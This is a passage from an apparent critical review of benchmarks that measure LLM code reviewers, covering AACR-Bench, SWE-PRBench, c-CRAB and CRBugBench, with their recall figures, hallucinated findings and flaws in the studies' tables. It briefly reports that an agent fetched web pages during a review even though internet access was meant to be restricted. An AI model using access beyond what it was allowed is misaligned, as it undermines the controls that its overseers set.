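The programmer presumably wanted to check whether the type's name contains "cha", as `varchar` does. But Python's `find` returns the position of the text, or −1 if the text is absent, and Python treats every number except 0 as true. The condition is therefore true for `varchar` (3) and also for `integer` (−1), and false only for names that start with "cha". Claude's comment described this correctly, but Zhang and colleagues mark it as incorrect and present it as a case of an agent fabricating problems that it cannot verify. Whether the programmer's mistake does any damage depends on the columns' default values.

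### Retrieval and a mislabelled table

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding retrieved snippets helps some models and harms others. In their main results table, BM25 retrieval lowers Claude's F1 from 14.5% to 10.0% and raises DeepSeek's from 9.7% to 15.6%. They suggest that retrieved code can be harmful noise for a model that already reasons well, and they recommend pairing DeepSeek with BM25.

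Their other table, which gives recall by level, contradicts this. With BM25, Claude found 46.68% of the 754 hunk issues, 41.31% of the 518 file issues and 38.63% of the 233 repository issues. That makes 352 + 214 + 90 = 656 of 1,505 issues, or 43.59%. The main table gives 35.75% as Claude's recall and 43.59% as GPT-5.2's.

The same sum works for the other models. All five BM25 totals appear in the main table, but each is beside the wrong model's name. To match the results by level, the rows labelled Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-5.2 and Qwen would have to be relabelled DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen, Claude and GPT-5.2, respectively. The rows for embeddings and for no added code need no relabelling.

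In principle the mistake could be in the table of levels instead, but the number of comments points to the main table. As printed, BM25 cuts DeepSeek's average from 2.29 comments per hunk to 0.89 and raises Qwen's from 1.02 to 2.39. With the labels corrected, no model's average moves by more than 0.12. The effects on F1 disappear as well:

| F1 | No added code | BM25, as printed | BM25, labels corrected | Embeddings |
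|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14.5% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 14.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% | 14.4% |

After the correction, BM25 changes each model's F1 by at most 0.7 points, and embeddings change it by at most 1 point. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, still has the original labels, and the benchmark's documentation doesn't mention a correction.

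Retrieval did not help even with repository issues, which were supposed to need it. The five models' average recall on these issues was 31.4% with no added code, 30.4% with BM25 and 30.3% with embeddings. There were 233 such issues, so a difference of one point is two or three issues.

The snippets may have been the wrong ones. For the Russian translation file, BM25 fetched a function that handles arrow keys in a menu and a pair of import lines, when the useful text would have been the same entry in the other language files. Similar code is often not the relevant code. In the shop example, an embedding search for code like `last_orders` might well rank another function that sorts a list above the refund function that calls `last_orders`. Looking up the callers of `last_orders` would find the refund function directly.

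*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests retrieval directly on 427 samples from 25 repositories. Some samples involve finding context for a review. No retrieval method was best on every task, and the methods' confidence scores were poor at identifying cases where code from the repository would not help. A system that always adds three snippets does not check for those cases.

AACR-Bench therefore gives little reason to think that extra code harms a critic. It also gives little reason to think that context is useless, because a critic given three irrelevant snippets still lacks the context it needs.

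### Why the agents said so little

All five models found far fewer issues as agents in Claude Code, where they could open any file, than they did from single hunks. On the repository issues, Claude's recall was 13.77% as an agent and 38.63% without added code, while GPT-5.2's was 3.45% and 42.92%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents become so occupied with other files that they overlook plain mistakes in the diff.

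The difference between the prompts is a simpler explanation. The hunk-by-hunk critic was told to comment on readability. The agent was told not to report style preferences, general concerns about code quality, nitpicks, "potential issues that 'might' be problems", or anything it was not certain of. It also had to start a separate agent to check each issue before posting it. But 626 of the 1,505 reference issues concern maintainability and readability, so an agent that followed its instructions strictly would have ignored many of them. The agent's prompt also discouraged cautious warnings, which some other reference issues are, such as one that a token "could be nil" (Go's word for a missing value).

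The different instructions can't fully explain the agent's low recall. Even if it had skipped all 626 of those issues and found every other one, its recall would have been 58%. Its actual recall was 3% to 10%, so it also missed most of the defects it was free to report. But because the prompts differed so much, the experiment can't separate the effect of searching the repository from the effect of being told to report less.

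Zhang and colleagues also report that agents reverse the usual pattern and do better on issues that need more context. Four of the five models had higher recall on repository issues than on hunk issues, while GLM had lower recall, but the four models' gains were small. DeepSeek had the largest, finding 8.00% of repository issues (about 19 of 233) and 4.28% of hunk issues (about 32 of 754).

In these agent results, Claude's overall recall of 10.10% is lower than its recall on each of the three levels (11.95%, 16.84% and 13.77%), which is impossible if both tables cover the same issues. The totals for DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen are also lower than their results by level imply, and swapping labels does not fix them. The two tables may cover different sets of pull requests. The reversed pattern is a weak result until someone explains the mismatch.

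### The same benchmark with newer models

In August 2026 Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, tested six newer models on AACR-Bench. They compared their own review agent with the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex, and gave it less freedom than those general-purpose tools:

1. Fixed rules choose which changed files to review and supply a checklist for each type of file.
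2. A separate agent reviews each file. It has six tools, which let it read files, search for names or text, look at the diff of another changed file, post comments and finish. Each tool limits how much it returns, and the agent normally has at most 30 steps.
3. The same model then sees only the diff and the proposed comments, and deletes any comment that the diff contradicts. It can't add new ones.

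The final filter would catch the false claim that the shop's diff removed a line that is still there. It keeps any claim about code outside the diff, because the agent may have seen evidence that the filter lacks, so an invented bug involving another file would get through.

| Model | OpenCodeReview: comments | Precision | Recall | Built-in reviewer: comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
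| Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,096 | 25.2% | 18.3% | 4,260 | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 820 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 3,742 | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 624 | 30.6% | 12.7% | 2,945 | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

The built-in reviewer was Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the other models. OpenCodeReview had the higher F1 with every model, and its best score of 25.1% is well above anything in the original study. Its advantage over Claude Code came from writing fewer comments. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code wrote about 5,100 more comments than OpenCodeReview and matched 134 more issues, fewer than three per hundred extra comments. Codex was the only reviewer that OpenCodeReview beat on both precision and recall.

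The results support the idea that instructions, more than access to files, determine how many comments an agent writes. In the original study, Claude Code averaged two comments per pull request with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a strict prompt. With Claude Opus 4.6 and the tool's own review command, it averaged 30. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and tool versions also differ, but agents can evidently write many comments. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, also in Claude Code, wrote a fifth as many comments as Opus 4.6 and matched fewer than half as many issues.

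Li and colleagues compared their own product, OpenCodeReview, with its rivals on AACR-Bench, a benchmark that five of them had helped to build. OpenCodeReview's checklists cover correctness, security, performance and maintainability, the same four categories of issue as AACR-Bench. A general reviewer that concentrates on serious bugs would lose recall for ignoring the rest. Some of the benchmark's reference comments also came from an internal review system at Alibaba, the company behind OpenCodeReview, and it is unclear whether OpenCodeReview was developed from that system.

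Li and colleagues credit much of the system's precision to its final filter, but they don't report results without it. They also don't break down the results by how much context each issue needs, so it's unclear whether the system finds more bugs that cross files, as intended, or just reports local ones more selectively.

### SWE-PRBench: three sizes of prompt

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested a different way of adding code. The benchmark contains 350 pull requests from 65 projects, and its reference issues are the comments that human reviewers made at the time. Kumar ran eight models on 100 of the pull requests. Each model saw every pull request in three versions:

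- The diff version had the title and other basic information, a short summary of the change written by a language model, and the diff. It held about 2,000 tokens.
- The file version added code from the changed files and, for some languages, notes on how settings reach the code that uses them. It held about 2,200 tokens.
- The test version added the outlines of related tests and held about 2,500 tokens.

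The models received one prompt and could not search for anything else. An LLM judge labeled each comment as matching a human comment, plausible but unmatched, or fabricated. This avoids treating every unlisted comment as noise, as AACR-Bench does.

| Model | Score, diff | Score, file | Score, test | Human issues found, diff | Comments judged fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
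| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 30.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 22.3% | 41.7% |

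Kumar says in the abstract that the models found 15% to 31% of the human-flagged issues in the diff version, but the published results for that version range from 21% to 31%. Several of the models were already old in March 2026, and all of them are well behind current models.

Kumar describes the detection rates as far below the level of human experts, but did not test any human reviewers on these pull requests. The reference comments came from human reviewers, and a second reviewer would surely miss some of them. Kumar guesses from earlier research that a second reviewer would find 50% to 70% of them.

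The models also did not receive all of the code. Every version limits the diff to 800–1,200 tokens and at most four files, and leaves out whole files that do not fit. The median pull request in the full benchmark changes six files and adds 158 lines, which alone would exceed the token limit at roughly ten tokens a line. A critic has little chance of finding an issue in a file that the prompt omits. The program ranks files partly by "comment density". If that refers to reviewers' comments, the prompt was more likely to include the files with the most issues.

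The matching may err in the critics' favour. After the judge finishes, a program compares the remaining non-fabricated comments with the remaining human ones and can pair them if their similarity is at least 0.30. Two comments in the same file get 0.15 added to that score, so their wording may need to be only slightly similar. Kumar set the threshold on a sample of just 30 comments.

The share of fabricated comments, 19% to 42%, only approximates the rate of hallucinated bugs, because a comment counts as fabricated if it makes a false claim or refers to code outside the prompt. A correct guess about another file could therefore be counted. The prompt also told the models to aim for four to six issues per pull request, which encourages a critic that has found only two good points to add more. The judge seems fairly reliable, though. It agreed with an independent application of the rubric on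 25 of 30 comments, and a second model agreed with it on about 79% of 127 comments.

### Does attention dilution explain the drop?

All eight models scored lower in the test version than in the diff version. Kumar attributes this to attention dilution, in which a model attends less to the relevant text as more text surrounds it. On this account, the models could no longer reliably tell changed lines from unchanged ones. This suggests giving critics only the diff.

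The prompts are very short for this kind of explanation. The fullest version holds 2,500 tokens, less than a third of the average prompt in the Defects4J study of whole Java files. OpenCodeReview used 350,000 to 750,000 tokens per pull request, though over many steps. Kumar accepts that length alone can't be the cause, since the versions differ by only 500 tokens, and blames the kind of text added.

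Dilution should also get worse as the prompt grows, but the first 200 added tokens lowered the average score by 0.037 and the next 300 by only 0.005. Most of the drop therefore came from something about the file version. Mistral Large and Mistral Small improved when the 300 tokens were added, so Kumar's statement that all eight models "degrade monotonically" is wrong.

The scores for each type of issue support the same conclusion. Kumar sorted the pull requests by whether the main evidence was in the changed lines, in the surrounding file or in other files. Scores on problems visible in the changed lines changed little in the file version, though they should have fallen if the models had lost track of those lines. Claude Sonnet's score went from 0.18 to 0.19, and DeepSeek's from 0.21 to 0.19. On problems that involved the surrounding file, which the extra code was meant to help with, Sonnet's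 score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10.

A likely cause is that the extra code was out of date, because the program always takes it from the version *before* the pull request. For the shop's first diff, which deletes `reverse=True`, the prompt would also contain the old `last_orders` function with `reverse=True` still in it. A critic that relied on that function would conclude that the list is sorted correctly. In other cases, a critic might report a problem that the change has just fixed. Old code can be useful if it is labelled as old, but beside a diff it can easily confuse the critic, most of all when the critic has to combine the change with the rest of the file.

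The extra code may also have displaced part of the diff. Kumar allots 400 to 800 tokens to code from the changed files, but the whole prompt grows by only 200. If both figures are right, other parts of the prompt must have shrunk by at least 200 tokens, and the diff is the largest of them.

Nor is it clear that the models found fewer issues. Kumar gives each model's detection rate only for the diff version. The scores that fell are a mixture:

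```text
score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity to the human comment
        + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency
        − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible comments
```

If the fabricated share rose by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed, the score would fall by 0.05, more than the average drop of 0.042 from the diff version to the test version. A drop in the score therefore can't easily distinguish a critic that invents more issues from one that finds fewer real ones. These failures need different fixes, since a filter can remove invented issues but can't recover missed bugs.

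Kumar's own development work also shows that some context beyond the diff helps. Adding the 200-token summary of the change reduced fabricated comments, and Kumar calls it the most worthwhile improvement to the prompts. All three versions include the summary, so even the "diff only" critics benefited from extra context.

A cleaner experiment would keep the diff fixed and add either current relevant code, outdated code or unrelated code, using the same number of tokens each time. If dilution is the problem, unrelated code should do about as much harm as outdated code. If outdated code is the problem, replacing it with the current version should remove most of the harm, and the added code might even help.

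## Comments that match no human comment: c-CRAB

AACR-Bench and SWE-PRBench used an LLM judge to decide whether a critic had made the same point as a reference comment. Khan and colleagues note that most code review benchmarks with such judges don't report how well the judges agree with people, and they call scoring by execution "rare but essential". c-CRAB, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, scores reviews with executable tests. Four review tools passed only 20% to 32% of the tests, and most of the tools' comments matched nothing a human reviewer had asked for. But most of the comments the researchers checked by hand were useful by their standard, so the low scores don't measure how often the tools invent bugs.

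### From a comment to a test

The benchmark starts with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests from an earlier collection, SWE-CARE. GPT-5.2 discards comments that raise no concrete, checkable problem, such as questions and thanks, which leaves 595. For each of these, it takes the comment and the affected file before and after the fix, and writes a test that must fail on the earlier version and pass on the later one. If the test doesn't do this, GPT-5.2 gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. This produces working tests for 481 comments.

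One of the tests comes from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots. A programmer had added a check that rejects button layouts with more than two dimensions. The check looks at `keyboard[0][0]`, the first button in the first row, and a human reviewer noticed that nothing had yet established that the rows were lists. If the input is `[1]`, the first "row" is the number 1, and Python raises an error when a program asks for the first item of a number. Stripped to its essentials, the test is

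```python
assert check_keyboard_type([1]) is False
```

The test fails on the submitted code because the function crashes before returning anything. Codex's review described the same crash and gave two more inputs that cause it, `[]` and `[[]]`. When the coding agent revised the function using that review, the test passed. An embedding comparison scored the similarity of the two comments at only 55 out of 100, which doesn't settle whether they make the same point.

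The database field with the 200-character limit, described earlier, belongs to PostHog, an analytics product, and holds a list of column names. The human reviewer worried that someone might enter three names of 60 characters each and run out of space. But PostHog uses the web framework Django, and in the line of code that Zhang and colleagues print, the limit applies to each name separately, so three such names fit easily. Claude Code described the risk more accurately, as one very long name exceeding the limit. Its review failed because it proposed a higher limit, while the test only searches for the word `TextField`. The human's fix is still more robust, but the example given to justify it is false and would have been a hallucinated bug if a critic had written it.

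Of the final 234 tests, 192 (82%) inspect the source text in this way and 42 run the code. Two of the researchers checked whether 50 tests captured the human comments. They report 84% agreement, which seems to be how often the two gave the same answer rather than the share of tests they approved.

### Why human reviewers score 100%

The final benchmark has 184 pull requests. Each tool reviews all of them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then revises the code using the tool's comments, without seeing the tests.

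| Reviewer | Comments | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the text (192) | All tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The four tools together passed 97 of the tests, or 41.5%. Claude Code passed 75 of those, so the other three added only 22 with their 2,192 comments.

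Zhang and colleagues report a 100% pass rate for human reviewers and describe a clear gap between them and the tools. The 100% results from how they selected the tests. In the last step of building the benchmark, they gave the coding agent each human comment and kept the test only if the agent's revision passed it. This removed 247 of the 481 tests, so the human comments' pass rate before that step was 49% (234 of 481).

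The filter was reasonable, because a test that the agent can't pass even with the right advice is a poor measure of a critic. Some of the discarded tests may have required details that no comment mentioned. However, the filter also removed any tests that the agent failed with the human comment but might have passed with a tool's comment. A fairer human score would come from a second person reviewing the same pull requests without seeing the first review, but the study did not include such a review.

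The results also don't include a run in which the coding agent revises the code without a review. Claude Code can review code itself, and it might notice the crash on `[1]` while changing the function for another reason. Without that baseline, it's unclear how many of the passes were due to the tools' comments.

A single pass-or-fail result after one revision also hides partial progress. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) proposes tracking each concern through every revision to distinguish full repairs from partial ones and to catch problems that come back.

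### Many comments, few matches

On the tests that run the code, Codex, Claude Code and PR-Agent each passed 16 of 42, though Codex wrote only about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. Devin wrote the most comments and passed 13. These results show no sign that writing more comments helped the tools find more faults in behaviour. With only 42 tests, though, a real difference could easily go unnoticed, because 16 passes are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 53%.

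Claude Code's lead comes entirely from the tests that inspect the text, where it passed 59 and Codex passed 31. It may have raised more points about naming, documentation and design, which such tests often check. Or its larger number of comments may have led the coding agent to make more edits, some of which happened to contain the expected words. The number of comments can't be the whole explanation, because Devin wrote slightly more than Claude Code but passed only 45.

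Overall, Codex wrote about 7 comments for each test it passed, PR-Agent 10, Claude Code 18 and Devin 23. A false comment lowers the pass rate only if the coding agent acts on it and breaks the behaviour or wording that a test checks, so a tool could probably raise its score by writing more comments. c-CRAB measures recall, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't evaluate the additional comments.

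### What the unmatched comments contain

The four tools wrote 3,528 comments and passed tests 234 times in total, counting a test once for each tool that passed it. (The benchmark also happens to contain 234 tests.) If each pass represents one matching comment, about 7% of the comments matched a human comment. Counting all the others as errors would give the tools a 93% error rate.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 92 comments from six randomly chosen pull requests. Two of them read each comment with access to the whole repository and labelled 77 (84%) as useful. By that standard, the tools were wrong 16% of the time. Some of the 92 comments presumably matched a human one, but at the overall pass rates only about eight would have, too few to change the result much.

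Six pull requests are a small sample for a claim about four products. Comments on the same change also tend to be right or wrong together, for example if several tools misunderstand the same function, so the 92 comments are less informative than 92 independent ones would be. The definition of "useful" is generous too, since it covers any comment that points out a valid issue or suggests an improvement. The suggestion to rename `n` to `limit` in the shop's code would probably qualify, although it is a nitpick.

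The 84% is therefore better evidence that most comments were not false than that most were worth a programmer's time. Even the first conclusion depends on whether the two researchers, who did not maintain the projects, could recognise false claims. The tool with the most comments in the sample (40) also had the lowest share of useful ones (78%).

A tool can score well on usefulness and still miss nearly every serious bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests, each with a known defect. LLM judges sorted the comments into reports of that defect, other valid suggestions and noise. Style remarks could count as valid, and the prompt reserved "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. For Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% of comments counted as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems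 found about a third.

People also disagree about which comments are useful. Three experienced developers labelled 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, and agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A difference of a few points between two tools' usefulness scores means little if the labels vary this much from one developer to another.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, made a larger check with stricter categories. They had GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, review files from 179 Java and Python pull requests. It fully matched 45 of 447 human comments, or 10%. It also wrote 1,189 comments that matched no human comment even partially, and the researchers examined 292 of these:

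| Verdict on the unmatched comment | Comments | Share of those judged |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 32% |
| Not judged, for lack of project knowledge | 23 | – |

Generic comments asked the programmer to double-check something, suggested that more changes might be needed, or summarised the change. Counting them as useful would have raised the useful share from 43% to 75%, much closer to the 84% for c-CRAB. The tools in c-CRAB are newer and probably better, but much of the difference could come from how "useful" is defined.

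One of the meaningful comments identified a bug in Certbot, a program that renews websites' security certificates. The code was supposed to shorten two long lists of domains, one for successful renewals and one for failures. This version has shorter variable names and leaves out the log messages:

```python
if len(renewed) > LIMIT:
    renewed = renewed[:LIMIT]
if len(failed) > LIMIT:
    renewed = failed[:LIMIT]
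```

The last line overwrites the list of successes with the failures and leaves the list of failures at its full length. GPT-4 Turbo pointed out the faulty assignment, which the human reviewers had missed.

Other comments were hallucinated bugs. GPT-4 Turbo warned that two new log messages could duplicate each other, although they were in opposite branches of a condition and could never both appear. In another project, it wrongly suggested that an annotation might be redundant because a second method already had it.

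Even for one model, the share of bad comments among the unmatched ones changed with the prompt. Crupi and colleagues gave the model all the changed files and as many of the files those import as would fit. The match with human comments fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of judged comments that were not meaningful rose from 25% to 48%. The model also commented much less, raising no issue in 56% of the pull requests. The model is old, so its trouble with long prompts is weak evidence about current models.

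Suggestions that programmers turn down are just as mixed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Of 383 AI suggestions that programmers had not adopted, 28.7% were incorrect, 24.0% concerned problems that someone had fixed differently, and 16.4% were unnecessary or already handled. The sample contained only suggestions that had received a reply, and more than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without one. Suggestions that received no reply could be incorrect more or less often.

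A low match rate with human reviewers therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, because the unmatched comments include real bugs and nitpicks as well as invented problems. Measuring hallucination requires checking the unmatched comments against the code. SWE-PRBench used an LLM judge to attempt such a check, and the judge labelled 19% to 42% of comments as fabricated.

### Different kinds of comment

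Part of the mismatch arises because critics and people comment on different things. Zhang and colleagues sorted the comments in c-CRAB into ten categories. The critics raised security, efficiency, compatibility and error handling about as often as people did, but they commented more on testing and robustness, such as how code handles unusual inputs, and much less on design, documentation and maintainability.

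The tools also passed tests derived from human comments about robustness and functional correctness more often than tests derived from comments about documentation or design. Their pass rates on maintainability tests ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to conventions that a reviewer learns by working on a project. In PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, a reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` in place of `IS_COLAB` to match existing code. A critic could not infer that preference from the change alone. They suggest recording such conventions in files that review tools can read, though this only helps with the ones someone thinks to write down.

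For some of these comments, failing to match the human isn't clearly a mistake. Crupi and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether method names that human reviewers had wanted changed were appropriate, and it approved all of them. Two competent programmers might also disagree about a name. But the model also approved every faulty `if` condition the researchers pointed it to, and these were actual bugs.

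AI reviewers in everyday use evidently comment often on maintainability, which complicates the claim that critics neglect it. Zhong and colleagues classified 278,790 review conversations and found that "code improvement", which covers clarity, style, structure and maintainability, was the most common type of comment for six of seven AI reviewers. It made up 49% to 62% of those reviewers' comments, close to the 49% to 55% for people. The exception was Cursor, 99% of whose comments reported defects. Critics' low scores on c-CRAB's maintainability tests may therefore mean that they choose different things to improve than people do.

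The clearest difference in that study was that people asked more questions than AI reviewers did. Requests to explain a change or the reasons for it made up 31% of people's comments on human-written code, while over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or code improvement. c-CRAB doesn't measure this difference because its first filter removes questions, which a test can't check, so it compares critics only with the testable part of human review.

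The overlap was even smaller for text that no test can check. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code reviewed changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. They recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns human reviewers had raised, such as rules that were false, outdated or unnecessary. These files contain prose rather than code, so the percentages don't apply to code review. But each agent had the full repository, so missing files are not a good explanation for what it overlooked.

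## Reviewers that can search the whole repository

A review agent can open any file in a project, so it could in principle find the shop's refund bug, whose evidence is in a file that the diff doesn't show. Yang and colleagues tested review agents on CRBugBench, their collection of bugs from project histories. The best agent reported 71.9% of the known bugs among its first five findings. When agents missed a bug, they had nearly always opened the file that contained it, and more than half the time they had commented on that file without identifying the bug.

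### Bugs from project histories

CRBugBench has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and another 800 from two private repositories at one large company. In 500 of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. To find these, the researchers started with 1.4 million review threads, removed unsuitable ones automatically, sampled up to 90 per project and had a language model discard comments about style, naming and anything else that wasn't a bug. This left 865 bugs, from which they drew the 500.

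In the other half, someone reported the bug after the merge. The researchers took the later repair and used `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the pull request that had last changed the repaired lines. This method often picks the wrong pull request, because the last person to edit a line may only have tidied it. A language model checked 1,168 pairs of repair and pull request and accepted 736. A further screen left 689, of which the researchers again used 500.

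The tracing method works poorly for some of the bugs that make repository access valuable. If the shop repairs the refund bug by changing `[0]` to `[-1]` in `refunds.py`, `git blame` points to the commit that added the refund line, which was correct until a later change in `orders.py` broke it. The language model would probably reject the pairing, and the bug would drop out of the benchmark. Bugs where a change breaks code it doesn't touch are therefore probably rarer in this half of CRBugBench than in real projects.

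### More bugs found, with more findings

The researchers ran ten models in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, using its standard review prompt. Each model ran at its highest available reasoning setting, up to "xhigh". The table shows seven of the models, and its last three columns are averages over the two halves.

| Model | Caught before merge, top 5 | Reported after merge, top 5 | Both, top 5 | Both, first finding only | Findings per review |
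|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 2.9 |

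Yang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, models released about five months apart. Most of that improvement came after the first finding. If a developer reads only the agent's top-ranked finding, the rise is from 36.2% to 42.3%. The score counts up to five findings per review, but Opus 4.6 usually wrote fewer, averaging about two. Opus 5 wrote four more per review and, counting the first ten findings, identified 29 more known bugs per 100 tasks, or one for about every 14 extra findings. Some of the other 13 may be real bugs that nobody had recorded, and others may be false.

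The comparison with people needs more caution. The researchers say that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together catch 82.1%. But humans score 50% because the researchers took half of the tasks from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs they had missed. If the researchers had used 700 caught bugs and 300 missed ones, humans would have scored 70%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is the more informative figure.

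On the private repositories, scores fell by up to 25.5 points. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but that difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap. The private repositories are also much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source ones. Models can't have learned the private code in training, but they may have seen some of the open-source bugs and repairs, which would make the open-source scores too high.

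In the open-source tasks, the odds that an agent found a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or a test run, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. An agent with a 50% chance of finding a bug of the second kind would have a 72% chance of finding a comparable visible one. Larger changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file lowered the odds, but the size of the repository had no clear effect. The amount of code the agents had to connect seems to have hampered them more than the amount they could search.

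### Opening the right file is the easy part

The researchers examined where the six strongest models failed by comparing the files each agent opened and commented on with the file that held the bug.

| Outcome | Share of reviews | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the faulty file | 4.4% | 10% |
| Opened it but reported nothing about it | 15.4% | 35% |
| Reported something about the file, but not the bug | 24.0% | 55% |
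| Identified the bug | 56.2% | – |

Opus 5 did better at both later steps. It commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of reviews and identified the bug in 75%, so in 16.9% it commented on the right file but missed the bug.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis rather than retrieval. The figures support this for the faulty file, but a reviewer can usually find that file by reading the diff. The figures don't show whether the agent opened the *other* files it needed. An agent that opens `orders.py`, never looks for the callers of `last_orders` and complains about a variable name would count as failing at diagnosis, although it failed because it didn't search. A comment on the right file that doesn't match the known bug might also be a correct description of something else rather than a wrong diagnosis.

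The researchers also read 20 tasks on which the agents' results had differed. Many failures involved knowledge missing from the diff, such as how the rest of the repository behaved or what an external library guaranteed. In others, the agents believed something they should have checked. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it was meant to do, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. Opening more files would not have prevented either mistake.

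Running the code might have. Agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running anything. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of turns against 6.9%) and also kept going longer, with half of its reviews lasting beyond 35 turns, compared with 17 for Sol. In one review of yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed code on them and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. (The researchers say they restricted internet access, so the restriction evidently had gaps. An AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.)

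*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 historical changes to large C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox. Each change had introduced a vulnerability or failed to remove one. The models could read the whole repository and found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, they reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different mechanism.

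One of these flaws closely resembles the refund bug. A change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, altered which kind of table number a function expected, and one unchanged caller still passed the old kind. On the benchmark, a reviewer gets credit for explaining that the mismatch leads to the wrong table, but not for a general warning about bounds on the same call. A developer who received only the warning might add a bounds check and leave the real flaw in place.

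Searching for bugs is much harder without a diff to start from. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find bugs in 20 whole repositories and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. With one prompt per repository, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 findings and recovered 0.6% of the known bugs. Splitting the repositories into 740 small groups of files and having the agent review each group with extra background raised recall to 7.9%. The agent could have read every file in the first setup too, but it didn't read them thoroughly enough to find many bugs.

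### Asking for more findings or more reviews

Copilot's standard prompt favours a short list of important findings. The CRBugBench researchers also tried a prompt that asked for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity. In other tests, one agent collected several independent reviews of the same change and merged them into a single list. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over both halves of the benchmark:

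| Setup | Known bugs in top 5 | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
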